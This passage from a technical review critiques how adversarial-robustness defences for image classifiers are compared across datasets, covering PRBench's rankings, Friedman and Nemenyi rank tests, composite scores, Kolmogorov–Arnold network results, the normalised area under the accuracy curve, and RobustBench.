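| TRADES | clean | KL divergence | 6 |
| MART | altered | KL divergence, larger when the network is unsure of the clean image | 5 |
| Adversarial logit pairing (ALP) | altered | squared distance between probabilities | 1 or 0.01 |
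| Clean logit pairing (CLP) | clean | squared distance between probabilities | 1 or 0.3 |
| KL-PGD | altered | none, but the attack maximises the KL divergence | none |

The training settings vary somewhat between datasets. Both logit-pairing methods use a weight of 1 on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and CINIC-10, and a smaller weight on the other four datasets. The attack used in training takes steps of 0.1 on MNIST, 1.25/255 on SVHN and 2/255 elsewhere. Tuning separately for each dataset is reasonable, but it means that ALP on SVHN and ALP on CIFAR-10 differ in their training settings as well as their images.

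With the weight changed to 0.01, ALP's penalty adds at most 0.02 to the loss, because the squared distance between two lists of probabilities can't exceed 2. ALP should then behave almost exactly like PGD training. It does on MNIST, with 91.5% under AutoAttack compared with 91.2% for PGD training, but on SVHN it is about 6 points ahead on all three networks. Such a small penalty is unlikely to cause this gap. The code may compare the logits, which have no upper bound, as Kannan and colleagues did, or the training may have differed in some other way.

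Comparison is also harder because "clean logit pairing" refers to two different methods. Kannan and colleagues used the name for a method that pairs two random training images and needs no adversarial examples. PRBench's version pairs each image with its own adversarial version, which is closer to what Kannan and colleagues called adversarial logit pairing. PRBench's 44.7% on SVHN is therefore not evidence for the original method, which broke down under strong attacks in Mosbach and colleagues' tests.

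### Whether the ranking holds

The next table gives the AutoAttack scores for the six methods, with each method's rank in brackets. The network is a ResNet-18 on the three colour datasets and a four-layer network on MNIST. The average ranks are calculated from the scores.

| Method | MNIST, 0.3 | SVHN, 8/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Tiny ImageNet, 8/255 | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALP | 91.45% (2) | 48.16% (1) | 48.41% (3) | 18.78% (2) | 2.00 |
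| MART | 91.77% (1) | 41.42% (6) | 46.94% (4) | 19.23% (1) | 3.00 |
| TRADES | 90.88% (5) | 43.97% (4) | 48.99% (2) | 17.72% (3) | 3.50 |
| CLP | 89.41% (6) | 44.66% (3) | 49.05% (1) | 17.10% (4) | 3.50 |
| KL-PGD | 91.33% (3) | 46.35% (2) | 44.77% (6) | 14.08% (6) | 4.25 |
| PGD training | 91.17% (4) | 42.13% (5) | 46.34% (5) | 16.33% (5) | 4.75 |

The ranking of the methods changes from one dataset to another. MART ranks first on MNIST and Tiny ImageNet but last on SVHN, while CLP ranks last on MNIST and first on CIFAR-10. The rank correlation between two datasets is 1 if the methods fall in the same order on both and −1 if the order is reversed. It is −0.09 between MNIST and SVHN, 0.09 between SVHN and CIFAR-10, and −0.54 between MNIST and CIFAR-10. With six methods, these values could easily arise by chance, but they give no reason to choose a method for photographs, or even for house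 numbers, by its rank on MNIST.

Some of the differences between defences are too small to be meaningful. CLP beats TRADES on CIFAR-10 by 6 images out of 10,000, and five of the six methods are within a point of each other on MNIST. PRBench gives one score for each combination and doesn't measure how much scores would vary between training runs. On Tiny ImageNet, MART ranks first and CLP fourth with a ResNet-18, but they swap places with a ResNet-34.

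Other differences in ranking appear with all three networks. ALP comes first and MART last on SVHN, while CLP and TRADES take the top two places on CIFAR-10. In these cases the ranking does seem to depend on the dataset, or on the settings used with it.

Robust overfitting probably explains much of the ranking on SVHN. After PGD training, the ResNet-18's accuracy under twenty-step PGD was 33 points higher on the training images than on the test images. The gap was 34 points for MART and only 15 for ALP. Sorting the six methods from smallest gap to largest gives the AutoAttack ranking, except that TRADES and CLP swap places. In Lin's experiments, stopping PGD training at its best point instead of at the end raised the AutoAttack score on SVHN by 7 points, which is more than ALP's lead over PGD training here. Choosing each network's best epoch on separate images could therefore change the SVHN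 ranking considerably.

A ranking based on one attack also doesn't show how much clean accuracy a method loses. ALP has the best average rank, but its clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 is 74.0%, 10 points below that of PGD training. On SVHN its clean accuracy is 88.1%, only 2 points below that of PGD training.

### Testing ranks instead of scores

Ranks have an obvious attraction for this problem. A score of 91% on MNIST and one of 19% on Tiny ImageNet have no common scale, but first place means the same on both. Janez Demšar recommended rank tests in 2006 for comparing classifiers over several datasets, starting with the Friedman test. If k methods were equally good, each would average a rank of (k + 1)/2 over many datasets. The test measures how far the average ranks R₁ to Rₖ over N datasets depart from this:

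χ² = 12N/(k(k + 1)) · ( ΣRⱼ² − k(k + 1)²/4 )

For the table above, k is 6 and N is 4. The squared average ranks add up to 78.125, so χ² is 48/42 × (78.125 − 73.5), or 5.3. It would have to exceed about 11.1 for significance at the usual 5% level. Six equally good methods would show a spread at least this large about 38% of the time. (The calculation is only approximate for four datasets.)

The Nemenyi follow-up test gives the smallest difference in average rank that counts as statistically significant between two methods. With six methods and four datasets, that difference is 3.8, but ALP and PGD training differ by only 2.75. If the average ranks stayed the same, separating even these two would take eight datasets.

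Adding more datasets is difficult because the test treats each one as independent evidence. CINIC-10 contains the CIFAR-10 images, so a method that does well on one will tend to do well on the other. New datasets can also change the averages. PGD training has the worst average in the table, but it comes first on the 50 ImageNet classes, with 31.8%.

Ranks also discard the size of a difference. CLP's 6-image lead on CIFAR-10 counts for as much as KL-PGD's lead of 1.7 points over CLP on SVHN. A rank test also requires every method to be tuned with equal care and scored on every dataset. It can therefore be useful inside a benchmark such as PRBench, but it can't determine which defence is better when two papers tested different methods on different images.

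### Combining everything into one score

Zhang and colleagues also combine seven measurements into a composite score. The seven are clean accuracy, accuracy under twenty-step PGD, two measures of robustness to random changes, two gaps between training and test images, and training time. They first rescale each measurement m to run from 0 to 1:

(m − lowest)/(highest − lowest)

Lower is better for the gaps and the training time, so their scales are reversed. The composite score is a weighted sum, and the adversarial training methods score highest when the weights are equal.

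The rescaling removes the units but makes each method's score depend on the others in the comparison. On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, accuracy under twenty-step PGD ranges from 0% for ordinary training to 54.08% for ALP. PGD training reaches 49.46%, which rescales to 0.91. If the methods designed without strong attacks in mind are left out, the lowest accuracy becomes 46.53% and PGD training's rescaled score drops to 0.39, even though its network is the same.

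The speed score has the same weakness. An epoch of PGD training takes 30 seconds and the slowest method takes 160, which gives PGD training a speed score of 0.83. Without that method, the slowest takes 61 seconds and PGD training's score falls to 0.53. The composite also measures robustness with PGD rather than AutoAttack, and this choice favours TRADES and CLP on SVHN. Someone who knows what matters in their application would do better to look at the separate measurements.

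PRBench is mainly about probabilistic robustness, the probability that a network still labels an image correctly after a random change within the limit. Zhang and colleagues estimate it from 100 random changes per image and conclude that adversarial training improves it with little or no extra effort. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, it averages 97.6% after ordinary training and 99.6% after PGD training.

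These averages cover only the images that each network labels correctly before any change, whereas robust accuracy covers all test images. Multiplying by clean accuracy gives a rough figure for the whole test set. (It ignores the few wrong answers that noise happens to correct.)

| Random changes to a ResNet-18's test images | Ordinary training | PGD training |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, limit 8/255 | 92.6% | 83.5% |
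| CIFAR-10, limit 0.12 | 44.6% | 79.5% |
| SVHN, limit 8/255 | 95.5% | 89.9% |
| SVHN, limit 0.12 | 89.8% | 88.1% |

By this measure, the ordinary network does better than the PGD-trained one on both datasets at a noise level of 8/255, and on SVHN even at 0.12. On CIFAR-10, the PGD-trained network does better when the noise is stronger. Zhang and colleagues rightly object to giving a network credit for being consistently wrong, but counting consistently misclassified images as failures would address this better than leaving them out.

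### Kolmogorov–Arnold networks on SVHN and CIFAR-10

PRBench compares training methods, while Meymani and Razavi-Far compare three Kolmogorov–Arnold network designs under several defences. These networks learn their own activation functions. KAN-Mixers cuts the image into patches and mixes information between them, and KANICE and PoolKANNeXt combine learned functions with convolutional layers. The table shows scores, averaged over five runs, for the adversarially trained networks under FGSM at a limit of 0.03 and under 100 steps of PGD from three starting points at 8/255.

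| Network | CIFAR-10, FGSM | CIFAR-10, PGD | SVHN, FGSM | SVHN, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KAN-Mixers | 54.9% | 41.4% | 76.5% | 68.9% |
| KANICE | 63.3% | 37.3% | 71.1% | 50.8% |
| PoolKANNeXt | 64.0% | 54.6% | 69.5% | 63.0% |

Under PGD, the best design is PoolKANNeXt on CIFAR-10 and KAN-Mixers on SVHN, so the ranking of architectures changes between datasets, as the ranking of training methods does. Part of this may be due to differences in training, since KANICE was trained for 200 epochs, KAN-Mixers for 50 and PoolKANNeXt for 30, each with its own learning rate. FGSM results don't predict PGD results either. On CIFAR-10, KANICE is almost level with PoolKANNeXt under FGSM but 17 points behind under PGD.

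These scores look too high to compare with PRBench's. Without any defence, the three designs kept 11.9% to 37.6% accuracy on SVHN under the same PGD attack, while an ordinary ResNet-18 in PRBench kept 0.8% after only 20 steps. Gradient masking or the pixel scale could explain the difference. Meymani and Razavi-Far rescale SVHN images by dividing by a standard deviation of about 0.2, so a limit of 8/255 applied after this step would be only about 1.6/255 on the original scale. They describe keeping pixels between 0 and 1, which suggests that they applied the limit before rescaling, but running the attack on an ordinary ResNet would settle the question.

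The listed settings for the Carlini–Wagner L2 attack include no perturbation limit, so it should succeed on nearly every image. Yet the undefended networks kept 61% to 72% accuracy on SVHN, which is one of Athalye and colleagues' warning signs. Meymani and Razavi-Far conclude that randomised smoothing works well against this kind of attack, because KAN-Mixers with smoothing had the highest score, 72.6%. But the same design with no defence had 72.1%, so the result is better evidence that the attack wasn't working than that smoothing helped.

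The attacks on smoothed networks used the gradients of the network without smoothing, so they tested how well adversarial examples transfer. An attack on the smoothed network itself might do more damage.

Their certified distances are also larger than their sampling supports. With noise of standard deviation 0.25 and 64 noisy copies per image, they report an average certified L2 distance of 1.18 for PoolKANNeXt on CIFAR-10. Even if all 64 copies get the same answer, one can be 99.9% confident only that the true probability of that answer is above 0.90. Cohen and colleagues' formula then gives a distance of about 0.32. The larger distances seem to come from treating the observed share of answers as the true probability. The certified accuracies should be much less affected, because they are for distances of at most 8/255 (0.031).

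### The normalised area under the accuracy curve

Choosing a single perturbation limit is somewhat arbitrary, and networks also start from different clean accuracies. Kunhardt, Deza and Poggio proposed a measure in 2021 to deal with both. Let a(ε) be the accuracy under attack at limit ε. The measure takes a range of limits from ε₀ to ε₁, finds the area under the accuracy curve and corrects for the accuracy at the start. Scaled so that a network that loses nothing gets 1, it is

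A = 1/(ε₁ − ε₀) · ∫ a(ε)/a(ε₀) dε, taken from ε₀ to ε₁

In an invented example, network P's accuracy falls in a straight line from 90% to 30% as the limit rises from 0 to 0.1, and network Q's falls in a straight line from 60% to 40%. P averages 60% over the range, and dividing by its starting accuracy of 90% gives A = 0.67. Q averages 50%, and dividing by 60% gives A = 0.83. Q counts as more robust because it keeps a larger share of its starting accuracy. But P is more accurate at every limit below 0.075, so a high A is not a reason to prefer a network in practice.

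Kunhardt and colleagues applied the measure to LeNet (a small convolutional network), a 50-layer ResNet and a fully connected network. The MNIST networks were more robust than the CIFAR-10 networks. To separate the effect of the images from that of the task, they blended digits with CIFAR-10 photographs and trained some networks to name the digit and others to name the object. Robustness depended on the task even when the images were the same. It also depended on the images, and sometimes carried over from earlier training on other images. Differences in robustness remained between networks of equal accuracy.

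The blended images are a good way to study why datasets differ. The measure itself is less reliable for ranking defences, for three reasons.

First, Kunhardt and colleagues used only FGSM, and a curve from a weak attack can rank networks in the wrong order. Applying the formula to the FGSM scores that Meymani and Razavi-Far give for CIFAR-10 at limits up to 0.09 gives an A of 0.74 for the adversarially trained KANICE and 0.70 for PoolKANNeXt, but under PGD at 8/255, PoolKANNeXt leads by 17 points. The formula does not require FGSM, and a curve of AutoAttack scores would avoid this error but take more computing time.

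Second, no single range suits both digits and photographs. Suppose the accuracy of two photograph classifiers falls in a straight line from 100% to zero, reaching zero at a limit of 0.03 for one and 0.06 for the other. Over the MNIST range of 0 to 0.3, they score 0.05 and 0.10, and most of each curve is zero. Over a range of 0 to 0.03, they score 0.50 and 0.75, but a good MNIST network would lose almost no accuracy there. Giving each dataset its own range would bring back the original problem of unequal limits.

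Third, the measure doesn't correct for differences in how well guessing works on each dataset. An SVHN network that always answers "1" gets about 19% right at every limit. Its accuracy never falls, so A is exactly 1, the best possible value. Subtracting the score of a constant answer before dividing would catch this case, and comparing a 10-class dataset with a 100-class one requires a correction of this kind anyway.

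### A fixed test on one dataset

RobustBench, which Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues published in 2021, ranks networks separately for each dataset and norm, so it avoids comparisons across datasets. Each ranking uses a fixed limit and AutoAttack as the standard test. The L∞ limit is 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet. The rules exclude defences that behave randomly, have gradients of zero almost everywhere or run an optimisation loop for each image, because a fixed attack is likely to overestimate their robustness. These are much the same as the three kinds of gradient masking that Athalye and colleagues had found.

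Because the test is fixed, readers can compare results from different years. Brian Bartoldson and colleagues reported about 74% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 in 2024, up from the 70.7% that Wang, Pang and colleagues reached in 2023.

RobustBench lets entrants choose their network and training data, so it ranks finished networks rather than training methods. With a Wide ResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-10, PRBench's six adversarial training methods all score between 46.7% and 50.7% under AutoAttack. Wang, Pang and colleagues' network, which was also trained on generated images, scores 20 points above the best of them at the same perturbation limit. The choice among the six loss functions evidently matters much less than the supply of images and computing time, so a team with an ordinary defence and a very large budget may top the table.

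RobustBench's tables cover CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, but not MNIST or SVHN. The best defence in its CIFAR-10 table may not be the best on SVHN, because the rankings for the two datasets agree so little in PRBench. A comparable SVHN table would need AutoAttack even more than the CIFAR-10 table does, because PGD overstates robustness so much on SVHN. It would also need to record whether a team trained on the 531,131 extra images and how it chose the final epoch, since either can change a score by several points.
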